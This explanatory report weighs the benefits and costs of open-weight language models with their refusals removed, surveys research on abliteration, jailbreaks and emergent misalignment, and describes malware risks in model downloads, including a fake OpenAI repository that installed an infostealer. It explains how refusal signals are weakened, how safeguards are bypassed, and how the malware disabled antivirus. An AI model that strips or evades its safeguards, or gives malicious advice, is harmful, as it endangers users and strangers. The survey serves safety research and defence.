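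Content moderators could run into the same problem, since they have to show a model threats and slurs to sort them. Kucherenko and colleagues expect refusals to obstruct medicine, military work and human-rights reviews too, although they tested only legal material. In all these fields, the user needs the model to read something unpleasant and describe it accurately, which doesn't necessarily require a model that will also write instructions for a bomb. The results with the Swiss court judgments suggest trying several unmodified models on the actual documents first.

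Fiction writers are harder to satisfy this way, because they want the model to produce the unpleasant material. In his 2023 essay *Uncensored Models*, Eric Hartford gives the example of a novel whose villains rape, torture and murder, which many models would refuse to help with. Hartford makes the Dolphin models and had just published several uncensored models when he wrote the essay. He also defends erotic role-play, another lawful use, and the tags on modified models suggest that demand for it is large. Writers may still not need a modified model, since some open-weight models never had effective refusals.

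### Politically censored subjects

Some refusals protect a government rather than the public. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, declines many questions about Chinese politics. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) reports that a 70-billion-weight version broke off its reasoning immediately in almost every refusal. The break in reasoning seems to be more a symptom of refusal than a cause, because the model refused only 3 of 100 requests when the researchers cut the reasoning short themselves.

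Switching to another model may again be enough. *R1dacted* (2025) reports a test of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, also a Chinese company, on 10,030 politically sensitive prompts. The model clearly refused 13, mostly about the killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989. But that count would not include answers that repeated the official version or left out the deaths.

Removing refusals has a similar weakness. It can stop a model from declining a question about 1989, but it doesn't correct a slanted account. A historian would probably learn more by comparing answers from models made in different countries, and would still need to check them against other sources.

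Hartford makes a similar complaint about American models. He argues that models trained on ChatGPT's answers inherit a liberal and progressive bias, and that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims all deserve models of their own. He deleted refusals and biased answers from the training examples. A reader asked in the comments how Hartford could recognise bias without introducing his own, a fair question about any modified model presented as neutral.

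### What a downloaded model offers without unlocking

The woman who wanted her private letters summarised on her laptop can use OpenAI's official copy of the model, which also works offline and stays the same until she replaces it. Removing the model's refusals would not add to these benefits.

Members of the forum that Lee and colleagues studied had practical reasons to value privacy and stable models. One used AI models in therapy and had to keep patients' information private. Another had seen unannounced changes to a hosted model break a working system. Such changes are also a problem for researchers. Only one of the nine hosted models in Jordan's study was a fixed version, so anyone who repeats the tests later may be testing different models.

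The savings depend on how much someone uses the model. One forum member calculated that a very large job cost $20 in electricity at home and would have cost $400 through the cheapest hosted service. Another calculated that a new Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years before it became cheaper than using OpenAI's models. Members also complained about difficult installation and weaker performance, particularly in languages other than English.

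Running a model at home doesn't guarantee privacy. According to *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), confidentiality depends on the surrounding software, including how long it keeps prompts in memory, what it saves to disk and how well it separates the programs that use it. Some people have also left their local models reachable from the internet. These weaknesses matter more if users become less careful about what they share. *PrivacySIM* (2026) draws on a survey of 277 chatbot users in which those who ran their own models reported sharing most kinds of personal data more often than other users.

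Local users still depend on other people. Many of them rely on llama.cpp, a free program that runs open-weight models on ordinary computers. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) studied 7,681 changes to its code and found that control over local AI had moved towards hardware makers, model distributors and a few core maintainers. Hugging Face took over the project in February 2026.

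| Benefit | Is refusal removal needed? | What else could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer refusals of harmless requests | Seldom | Another model that refuses less; on some hosted models, the filter is the larger problem |
| Help with reproducing attacks | Sometimes | A model fine-tuned for security work; a developer's verified-access programme |
| Measuring what a model could do without safeguards | Yes | For hosted models, tests by the developer or its invited testers |
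| Analysing violent or offensive records | Usually not | Trying several unmodified models on the actual documents |
| Violent or erotic fiction | Sometimes | An open-weight model that its developer never trained to refuse |
| Answers on politically censored subjects | Seldom | Models from other developers, checked against other sources |
| Privacy and offline use | No | Any open-weight model in well-configured local software |
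| Lower cost | No | Any open-weight model, if the user has enough work for it |
| No sudden changes | No | Any downloaded model; a fixed version of a hosted one, where the provider offers it |
| Deciding for oneself what the model will answer | Yes | Only partly, by choosing among existing models |

### The argument from ownership

The benefit in the last row doesn't depend on any particular task. Hartford writes, "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He argues that a model on his own machine should work whenever he wants it to, as his toaster and his car do. He thinks refusals are appropriate for popular public chatbots, and he tells his readers that they are responsible for whatever they do with a model's output. He also argues that anyone who wants to give a model different values needs to start from one without OpenAI's values.

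Another argument is about power. The creator of the automated tool told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, the existing power structure will become permanent. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the website of the AI group fast.ai, argues that nobody can ensure that a general-purpose tool, such as a computer or a pen, will never cause harm. It concludes that rules meant to make the models themselves safe, instead of governing how people use them, could fail to prevent harm and still concentrate power dangerously.

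A misused AI model can harm strangers, such as the target of a fraud, whereas a misused toaster mostly endangers its owner's home. In *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, Hartford published a version of this objection that he had asked GPT-4 to write, which calls the toaster comparison flawed because AI can affect society far beyond its owner. He then asked for the opposite case, and GPT-4 argued that the law should punish misuse as it punishes bad driving. The driving comparison is awkward for his side because drivers need licences and cars carry number plates, whereas running a model on a private laptop leaves no record with any provider. This makes the responsibility that Hartford assigns to users difficult to enforce.

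Modified models can also harm users. Hunter worries less about the information these models give than about their tone. Some respond to a plan for a bomb with cheerful praise, and he fears what that could do to someone with no other social contact.

How much these drawbacks count against unlocking depends on how much harm the missing refusals add, which may often be little. Unmodified models already answer many harmful requests, and malicious projects make up perhaps a quarter, at most, of the applications built on modified models. Ownership also justifies running a modified model at home better than it justifies publishing one, since a publisher makes the choice for thousands of strangers and for anyone those users might harm.

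Dombrowski and colleagues found that the safety gap widens as models grow. If that trend continues, the ownership argument is most convincing for small models that fit on a laptop. Removing safeguards would add the most danger to the largest models, which people usually reach through a hosting company that decides what the models will answer.

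## What does removing refusals do to the model?

In tests, removing refusals leaves a model's general knowledge largely intact but affects its arithmetic and truthfulness more. In a large experiment with stock-market forecasts, edited models also made different decisions from the originals, even though the task never triggers a refusal. Producers usually claim that the edit removes only the refusals, and a lawyer or novelist who downloads a modified model relies on that claim.

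### One signal behind many refusals

A language model turns a request into long lists of numbers, called activations, and keeps transforming them until it produces a reply. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues compared these activations in 13 chat models and found a consistent difference between harmful and harmless requests. Strengthening this difference made the models refuse harmless requests, and weakening it made them answer harmful ones. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) describes this finding as the basis of abliteration, which builds the weakening into the model's weights.

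Weakening a single signal changes many answers at once because refusals of requests about explosives, fraud and pornography largely depend on it. Young cites an estimate that the weights critical to safety make up only about 3% of a model. Researchers still disagree about whether refusal depends on one signal or several. In one Llama model, a dominant signal governed refusal while smaller ones, such as one for role-play, adjusted it.

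*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) summarises research suggesting that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A model edited to remove refusals may therefore still recognise a harmful request but answer it anyway.

Removing refusals is likely to have side effects because nobody can isolate the refusal signal perfectly. Researchers estimate the signal by comparing two sets of requests, and any other difference between the sets, such as subject or tone, can end up in the estimate. An edit based on that estimate then also removes a little of whatever else it includes.

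Fine-tuning on examples without refusals produces a similar result, but the model can also pick up the examples' style, opinions and mistakes. Editing the weights directly teaches the model nothing new, but it can disturb abilities that depend on the same weights. Some producers don't say which method they used, so downloaders can't always tell which of these risks they are taking.

### Knowledge, reasoning and mathematics

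In the widest of these studies, Young used several methods to remove refusals from ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion weights, producing 42 edited models. Young then scored each one on five tests covering knowledge, reasoning, following instructions and writing code. The average score changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points, depending on the model. These averages could hide a larger loss on a single test, since a model that lost 21 points on one test and nothing on the other four would also show an average loss of 4.2.

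General knowledge holds up best. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) suppressed the refusal signal in six models and asked each one 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions. Five of the six scores moved by less than one point. The sixth, for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, fell from 74.7% to 72.6%, which could be chance with only 1,000 questions. As a control, suppressing a randomly chosen signal instead moved no score by more than 0.6 points.

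Removing refusals damages a model's maths more easily than its general knowledge. In 2025, Young compared several editing tools on three older models with 7 to 9 billion weights. General knowledge scores fell by less than 2 points every time. The largest drop and the largest gain in school maths both came from the same model, Yi-1.5-9B, which solved 70.89% of the problems before editing, 52.08% after one tool had edited it and 72.40% after another had.

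The damage may show up in maths first because a maths problem takes several steps, and a small error in an early step can spoil the final answer. Young also suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning share parts of the model, but did not test this. Each result comes from a single run, though a 20-point gap between two edits of one model is far larger than the test's margin of error.

The tools' own measure of damage is a poor one. Young's 2026 study capped each edit using a standard measure of how far the edited model's first piece of output on harmless prompts drifts from the original's. This drift was almost unrelated to how much ability the model lost. A comparison over whole answers was a moderately good guide to the loss. A low drift figure from a model's producer therefore doesn't show that the model kept its abilities.

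Removing more of a model's refusals can also reduce its average ability. Young adjusted one edit to leave fewer refusals, and the adjusted version lowered average ability by 21.4 points in a Gemma 4 model and 8.1 points in an older OLMo model. However, four publicly downloadable edited models refused less than Young's best edits of the same models and stayed within one point of the originals' average ability.

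Some results that seem to show that a model keeps its abilities after abliteration actually measure its willingness to answer. *Willing but Unable* (2026) reports that a code-writing model with 14 billion weights produced valid code for 95% or more of the test requests after abliteration, compared with 0% before, when it refused every request and so produced no code to check. According to the paper, this comparison measures willingness and not the quality of the code. An edited model can also agree to a task that it can't do. Young cites one experiment in which a similar edit raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 on a scale of 0 to 1, while the score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

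### Truthful answers

An independent test in 2026 compared Alibaba's official Qwen3.5-27B with an edited copy that had about 216,000 downloads. The edited copy scored 83.78% on general knowledge and the official version scored 84.44%, a difference small enough to be noise. The test also used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions whose popular answer is false, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body. The official version chose the true answer 40.27% of the time and the edited copy 34.52%.

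The official version got 329 questions right and the edited copy got 282, or 47 fewer. That is about six more wrong answers per 100 questions of this kind. A second way of scoring the same test showed a slightly larger drop, from 58.25% to 51.39%.

A second team found much the same result in a different model. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) addresses AI models that refuse to help court staff with descriptions of violent and sexual crimes. The team edited Meta's Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, and tested it on translating and summarising criminal rulings. Refusals fell from 6.8% to zero, and unrequested warnings about the content fell from 7.9% to 5.1%. On general tests, three measures of ability stayed within a point of the original, but truthfulness fell by 7.1 points. The edited model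 also became much easier to use for harmful requests.

That trade-off may be acceptable to the court, whose staff already know the languages and can check a translation against the original text. It would be worse for someone asking a modified model about an illness. The court may be able to avoid it, because adding one sentence to the standing instructions to identify the institution halved refusals without changing the weights. Kucherenko and colleagues found that refusals rose when users of a smaller Llama model claimed to be court counsel, so anyone who tries this should measure the effect.

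| Ability | Models | Change in score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Six models in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* | −2.1 to +0.7 |
| General knowledge | Three older small models, Young (2025) | −1.6 to 0 |
| General knowledge | The popular edited copy of Qwen3.5-27B | −0.7 |
| Average of five tests | 42 edited models, Young (2026) | −4.2 to +0.9 |
| School mathematics | Three older small models, Young (2025) | −18.8 to +1.5 |
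| Truthfulness | Llama 3.3, Wuhrmann and colleagues | −7.1 |
| Truthfulness | The popular edited copy of Qwen3.5-27B | −5.75 |

Removing refusals leaves a model's abilities roughly intact on average, but a particular modified model may still lose some ability. It also appears to reduce truthfulness, at least in the two models tested.

It is unclear why removing refusals would make a model less truthful. The edit may make the model more agreeable, and so more likely to repeat what people commonly say. Or declining a dangerous request and admitting ignorance may depend partly on the same internal mechanisms. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) looked for the internal signals behind three reasons for not answering: the request is harmful, the model lacks the knowledge, or the question is ambiguous. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means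 identical, the signals for harm and missing knowledge had a similarity of 0.19, a modest overlap that still had visible effects.

In one example, the researchers asked a small Qwen model who plays Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*, which has no such character. The model wrote in its reasoning that it could not recall her, and it gave no firm answer. With the harm signal turned down, the same model called her one of the main characters and named an invented actress.

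The study tested only two models, with 3 and 4 billion weights, and only in English. It also turned the signal down temporarily while the model ran, instead of editing the model permanently. TruthfulQA tests misconceptions rather than invented people, so the study doesn't directly explain the drops in the table. It does give users a reason for caution, since removing refusals to get franker answers may also make a model say "I don't know" less often.

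### Different decisions on the same evidence

Ability tests measure whether a model can find the right answer, but not which way it leans when no answer is clearly right. To measure that, Aleksander Fafuła, an independent researcher in Poland, had models play the research director of an investment fund in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026). Each week, the model read the same analysts' notes and debate about a company on the Warsaw Stock Exchange. It then predicted whether the share price would rise or fall, stated its confidence, and wrote a sentence admitting what might be wrong with its decision.

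Fafuła asked the official and edited versions of two models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, for predictions about 60 companies over 18 weeks. He asked for each prediction five times, for a total of 21,600. The official versions refused none of their 10,800 requests, so the edit should have made no difference if it removed only refusals.

The edited models predicted a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0) and 7.4 points for Qwen (5.0 to 9.7). Each version made 5,400 predictions. The Warsaw market rose over the period, but both versions of each model received the same evidence, and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell.

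The edited models also used fewer words that express doubt, such as "risk" and "uncertain", in their self-criticism. The rate fell from 3.7 to 2.7 per 100 words in Gemma and from 3.5 to 1.3 in Qwen, while words such as "although" and "despite" became more common. Average stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.109 in Qwen and fell by only 0.008 in Gemma. However, the share of Gemma's predictions with a confidence of 0.6 or lower rose from 16% to 30%.

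All of the models produced output in the required format every time and gave contradictory answers to repeated questions in only 5% to 9% of cases, which suggests that they had not simply become less capable. The extra optimism did not make them better at forecasting, and none of the four versions beat buying and holding the shares.

Only the shift towards optimism is a confirmed result, because Fafuła registered that hypothesis before collecting the data. He also expected the edited models to make fewer very unsure predictions, but hardly any version made them. He settled the list of doubt words after the run, so the finding about those words is exploratory. The same producer made both edited models, and all the predictions were in Polish, in one role and during one 18-week period. Fafuła says the optimism could reflect a general tendency to be positive. The paper is a draft by a single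 researcher, who has published the predictions and the analysis code so others can check them.

A consistent bias of this size would be hard to notice in conversation. It matters more when a program uses a model to make hundreds of similar decisions, such as which customer complaints to escalate, because the errors point the same way instead of cancelling out.

### Packaging mistakes

Fafuła first reached a different conclusion in a pilot, where the edited model gave no low-confidence answers. But the official and edited copies had been quantized with different tools, so compression could have changed the answers as much as the edit had. When he repeated the work with uncompressed files, edited Gemma gave more low-confidence answers than the original. The pilot's answers were also inconsistent across five attempts in 45% of cases, far more than in the later runs. He attributes this largely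 to compression noise and a more complicated prompt.

He then found another error in the new run. The producer of the edited Gemma had included an outdated chat template, the small program that arranges a conversation into the text a model reads. It wrapped the model's instructions in stray brackets and symbols. Fafuła noticed only because he compared the exact text each version received. He discarded the run and repeated it with Google's template and the same edited weights. The faulty template had made the optimism gap look smaller than it was.

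Home users can run into both kinds of mistake, particularly when they download a compressed copy from a redistributor who had no part in the edit. If the model gives rambling or confused answers, they can't tell whether the edit, the compression or the template is responsible. Replacing a faulty template can fix the problem, but damaged weights require a different download.

Nobody has worked out how much of the damage comes from careless packaging. It can't explain all of it, because Young and Wuhrmann's team made their own edits and still found losses in mathematics and truthfulness. The popular Qwen download is harder to judge. Its producer describes the method as a crude proof of concept, and the tester suggested making a cleaner edit of the same model to see how much loss would remain.

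### When narrow training spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported another risk of fine-tuning, which they called emergent misalignment. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as computer code with undisclosed security flaws, could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. A model that has lost its refusals gives harmful help when a user asks for it, but an emergently misaligned model may give malicious advice in response to an innocent question.

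Later researchers have reproduced the effect but disagree about how common it is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families and sizes. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights, and reported more severe effects in larger models. If that pattern holds, the risk is lower for the far smaller models that most people run at home, though these could still give occasional bad answers.

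Some of the disagreement may come from measurement. A model that has become worse at everything can give answers that look malicious, so *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* compares each harmful fine-tune with a matched harmless one and measures ability alongside behaviour. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of harmful and corrective training. They reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. A little corrective training seemed to repair models quickly, but most of the improvement disappeared once the researchers controlled for answer length. A producer may therefore not be able to undo the damage with a short course of good examples.

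The original model also affects the outcome. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that narrow training damaged behaviour broadly but unevenly across questions, and that a model's activations before this training helped predict where it would behave badly afterwards. None of the training schedules they tried taught the narrow task equally well while producing clearly better behaviour elsewhere.

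*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* gives more reason for hope about prevention, because its models learned most of the task before the wider misbehaviour appeared. In most cases, stopping training early avoided both the misbehaviour and a loss of truthfulness, and the models kept more than 90% of their performance on the task. These results are consistent with each other if the protection comes from training slightly less rather than from a better schedule.

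Researchers still don't know why training on narrow examples has such broad effects. The experiments used deliberately bad data, so they are weak evidence about a producer who deletes refusals from otherwise ordinary examples. They are more relevant to a producer who trains a model on harmful answers to make it comply, and who may get a model that is harmful in ways nobody requested. Hidden behaviour that someone plants on purpose is a separate danger.

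### What a jailbreak costs

A jailbreak can also make a hosted model's answers worse, sometimes considerably. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax, and *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) defines it as the share of the model's original accuracy that disappears when a jailbreak succeeds:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ original accuracy

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's accuracy that is lost when it is jailbroken. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly without a jailbreak and 60% with one, the tax is 25%. The calculation excludes failed jailbreaks, because a refusal isn't a wrong answer.

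Grading dangerous answers is difficult, so researchers can make a model refuse a harmless subject such as school maths, jailbreak it, and check its answers. According to Young, such experiments found accuracy losses of up to 92%, but this worst case is now a poor guide to the strongest models.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's models with multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy (20.4 percentage points). Opus 4.6, with the longest reasoning time allowed, lost an average of 7.7% (7.1 points), and only 2% under the strongest jailbreak. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 scored higher on every test than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

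Jailbreaks often bury or disguise a question in a lot of other text, and weaker models have more trouble recovering it. Reasoning suffered more than recall, with a loss across all the models of 21.8% on the test that demanded the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that demanded the least. Zhu and colleagues expect future models to lose even less, and they advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making answers useless.

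The researchers work for Anthropic and tested its own models, though their conclusion is not favourable to the company's defences. Casual users' losses would probably be larger than these averages, because most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers, and for each one the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result.

Multiple-choice questions are also easier than long tasks. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave an agent task to a version of Opus 4.6 that had no refusals to overcome. The extra text from a selection of the jailbreaks still reduced its performance by an average of 40%.

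## Can a model from an unknown developer infect the computer?

A downloaded model can infect a computer if the download includes code that the computer then runs. A file that holds only weights is much safer, because it contains numbers and no instructions to run. Home users are mainly at risk from an older type of model file that can contain instructions, and from running scripts included in a model's repository. This kind of infection is separate from how the model behaves, so a model may answer every question well while malware copies the user's passwords.

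### Numbers and instructions

Developers can save a model in a format that holds only data or in one that can also hold commands. A data-only format has a fixed layout with room for the weights and some descriptive details. Safetensors, which Hugging Face introduced in 2022, is one example. Another is GGUF, the format that llama.cpp reads and that redistributors commonly use for compressed copies, so someone who runs a compressed model on a laptop will usually open a GGUF file.

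The older format, pickle, comes from the programming language Python. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding saved data, and Python carries them out as it opens the file. Most of the instructions put the model's weights back in place, but others can call functions, including ones that start programs or change files, so an attacker can hide a command among them. The command runs as soon as the user opens the model. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found pickle files in circulation that stole login details or gave an outsider control of the computer.

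Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%), including some published by OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM. Using the format is therefore not a sign of bad intent, but the user has to trust whoever made the file. Some loading programs reduce the risk by carrying out only approved instructions. One of them also rejected 51 of the 252 harmless models in its evaluation, which gives users a reason to turn such protection off.

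A data-only file can still cause harm if the program reading it has a flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes one in llama.cpp. A specially made GGUF file could make the program write data beyond the memory it had set aside, an error that attackers can sometimes use to run their own code. The maintainers had fixed a similar mistake in the same part of the program but missed some cases. They have since fixed this flaw too, so only old copies of llama.cpp remain vulnerable to it.

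### Why some models come with scripts

Weights are useless without a program that combines them in the right way. Popular software libraries include such programs for standard designs, but not for new ones. A developer who invents a design, perhaps with a new way of keeping track of word order, therefore publishes a script with the weights so that users don't each have to write the program themselves. DeepSeek's R1 came with such scripts.

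Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for running models, asks the user's permission before it runs a repository's script. Once the user agrees, the script has the same access to the computer as any other program the user starts, and the library does not check what the script does.

*FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes flaws in the permission check in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library that people install about 200,000 times a day. The flaws let a malicious repository run its own code even though the user had not allowed it to. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, the library checked for permission at a different point from where it loaded the code. Version 0.38.0 moved the check to a point that all such code passes through, according to an advisory in GCVE, a vulnerability database.

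A milder fault affected Transformers itself. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026) reports that some versions saved one type of script to the user's disk before asking for permission. The library didn't run the script without consent, but the file stayed on the disk after a refusal and could run later, when the user loaded a model they trusted. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, knew of no fix as of 1 September 2026.

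Abliteration doesn't change a model's design, so an edited copy should rarely need a script that the original does not. If the official model loads without a script but the edited copy needs one, the downloader has good reason not to load the copy.

### The copied OpenAI release

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and blacks out personal details in text (The Hacker News, 2026). On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer found a malicious imitation near the top of Hugging Face's list of trending repositories. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the imitation did.

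The imitation's description matched OpenAI's almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's documentation. It differed only in telling users to download the whole repository and run a starter file. That file launched a script that simulated loading a model and displayed fake training results. The script then fetched a command from a public text-sharing page and ran it in an invisible window. Because the command was not in the repository, the attackers could change it without editing anything on Hugging Face.

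The command failed without any message on Macs and Linux computers and worked only on Windows. There, it downloaded a second program, which asked for administrator rights and then set Microsoft's built-in antivirus software to ignore the malware. That program started the malware through a scheduled task with a name like the Microsoft Edge updater's, then deleted the task. Nothing remained to restart the malware after a reboot, but a single run could be enough to copy what the attackers wanted.

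The malware was an infostealer, a program that collects valuable data and sends it to a thief. It took saved passwords and cookies from web browsers, login data from the chat service Discord, cryptocurrency wallets, files holding the keys to other computers, and screenshots of every monitor. Stolen cookies can let a thief into an account that is already logged in, without the password or the code from the owner's phone. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, the company KELA traced at least 347 million stolen login details to about 3.9 million computers infected with infostealers, an average of roughly 89 per computer.

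The repository reached the top of the trending list in less than 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer considers those numbers almost certainly inflated, since 657 of the accounts that liked it had names that followed one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name and surname followed by three digits. HiddenLayer doesn't report the number of victims, and the download count is a poor substitute because the files did nothing until somebody ran them on Windows.

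Some of the suspicious accounts also followed another publisher, which had uploaded six repositories on 24 April. All six contained a nearly identical script that fetched its command from the same page. Their names borrowed from well-known model families such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Five included "GGUF", and one of those five also included "uncensored". Someone who had learned that GGUF files hold only data might have trusted these repositories and overlooked the danger in the script.

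Hugging Face removed the imitation after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran one of these files on Windows to treat the computer as fully compromised and wipe it instead of trying to clean it. Victims should not log in to anything from that computer before wiping it. They should replace every password stored on it, end any open sessions, and move cryptocurrency to a new wallet created on another device.

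### How many models ask for permission to run code

Siddiq and colleagues counted the models that come with loading scripts on five model-sharing platforms. They included any repository whose tags or file names indicated such scripts, and everything on OpenMMLab, which has its own loading library. They also checked what safeguards each platform had as of October 2025.

| Platform | Repositories | With loading scripts | Share | Automatic malware scanning |
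|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 | 1.74% | Yes |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 | 3.20% | None documented |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 | 4.65% | None documented |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | 100% | None documented, but maintainers review contributions |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | 100% | None documented |

About 98% of the models on Hugging Face don't need a script, so a user who always refuses to run one can still use nearly all of them. The rest still number tens of thousands of repositories. None of the five platforms fully isolates scripts from the rest of the user's computer. People who download modified models from hubs other than Hugging Face may get less protection.

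The researchers then looked for problems in the scripts. Of 128,487 Python files, they found 67,009 that could run while a model loads. They searched these with three tools that detect weak code and one that recognises known malware. On Hugging Face, the three weak-code tools flagged 7.7%, 5.2% and 4.6% of the repositories with scripts. Most of the warnings were minor. One careless way of checking for errors accounted for 78% of the warnings from Bandit, the tool that flagged the most repositories.

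Other warnings were more serious. Many scripts opened pickle files or ran text as code. Bandit also found 3,803 places where a script downloaded something from Hugging Face without specifying a fixed version. According to Bandit's *B615*, an attacker could later replace the file, and the script would fetch the replacement. A user could therefore inspect a model carefully and later run different code.

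The malware tool found matches in 7.0% of the Hugging Face repositories, but about 83% of those matches were for a file format used in 3D design. Many of the others were for code that checks whether it is running on a simulated computer, which malware often does but legitimate software may do too. The researchers found no clear evidence of embedded malware.

That result is reassuring about the scripts examined, but the tool detects only patterns that somebody has already described, and it can easily miss a script that fetches its harmful command from elsewhere. The study also concentrated on scripts that run while a library loads a model, whereas the fake Privacy Filter's instructions told people to start a script by hand.

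The researchers also read 612 discussions in which developers mentioned the permission to run scripts. Many were about models that failed to load or cloud services that didn't allow the scripts. Some developers refused permission because they feared malicious code, and others downloaded the files and edited them by hand to avoid needing it. Some asked the libraries' maintainers to support more designs directly, which would make the scripts unnecessary. Others misunderstood the permission, thinking it only let the library read a model's descriptive information. The researchers agreed only moderately on which discussions were relevant, and the discussions came from people who had run into the permission setting, so they don't show how many developers share this misunderstanding.

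### Downloads and likes

Attackers can inflate a download count, as they almost certainly did with the fake Privacy Filter. Even genuine downloads are weak evidence of safety, because most people may never have inspected the file they downloaded.

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied how much care developers take with the models they use. They searched public code for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged, and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in 5,040 projects. One, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 projects. They then analysed 1,156 program files that used flagged models. None of the recurring patterns in those files included a check on who had made the model. A newcomer might take a model's wide use as a sign that others have checked it,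 when those others may have made the same assumption.

The database flags files that could run harmful code as well as files that do, so these findings don't show that thousands of projects contain malware. The flagged model that appeared most often was one that Hugging Face had made for its own software tests.

Likes are even weaker evidence than downloads. Anyone can create the accounts they come from, and in the May case nearly all the accounts that liked the imitation seem to have been fake. The trending list isn't an independent check either, since the imitation reached the top of it within a day. If a model's description was copied, it describes only the original model.

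### A publisher with a long record

A long record of work under a pseudonym is much better evidence that a file is safe than a download count. Some redistributors have published thousands of files under one account name, and strangers have used them, compared them and complained about them in public. Users would have many chances to notice an infected file from such an account, and its owner would lose a reputation that took years to build. Fake accounts can produce 667 likes overnight, but several years of detailed exchanges with users are much harder to fake. An established redistributor is therefore a safer choice than an account created last week, even if neither gives a real name.

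A developer's real name doesn't necessarily offer more assurance. The imitation in May relied on OpenAI's name, and it worked because people didn't check which account had published the files. Hugging Face gives some organisations a verified badge, which confirms who they are but doesn't mean anyone has audited their models.

A publisher's good record also covers only past files, and the next one may come from someone who has stolen the account. Siddiq and colleagues treat a hijacked account as one of their three main threats, because users are more willing to give permission to a publisher they already trust. The popular uploader behind most of the KeyRaider thefts may have repackaged tools without knowing they were infected. A redistributor who converts models automatically could make the same mistake and pass on a malicious script that the producer had added.

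Some companies have formal rules based on a publisher's reputation. Exoscale, a cloud provider, only runs models that need loading scripts if they come from publishers it has approved, such as Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Customers can ask it to review others. This keeps out unknown accounts but would not help if an attacker took over an approved one.

### What a scan badge means

Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that the site scans every file in a repository whenever its owner changes something and shows the result as a badge. A file without a badge may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed, so a missing badge does not mean the file passed.

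Scanners for pickle files produce many false alarms. Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 of the pickle files that Qin and colleagues collected, and labelled 5,840 safe, 2,998 worth caution and 21 unsafe. Qin and colleagues inspected the 21 files labelled unsafe by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were image-recognition models that used an ordinary Python function that attackers also use. In a separate test, PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses for these files, wrongly flagged 177 of the 697 harmless models it scanned. Users who see a caution label on a third of pickle files may well learn to ignore it.

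The sample contained only popular repositories, so the 21 files don't prove that an unsafe label is meaningless. Hugging Face may already have removed the worst files, or users may have avoided them. People should still avoid an obscure model that has the label.

Scanners also miss things. Qin and colleagues tested three, including PickleScan, on seven files packaged in ways that hide their contents, and none could read any of the files. Their own scanner examines how a file uses a suspicious function instead of flagging it by name. It caught all 92 malicious models in a test set of 1,051 and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. However, the same team designed the scanner and the test set, and attackers have not yet had a chance to adapt to the scanner.

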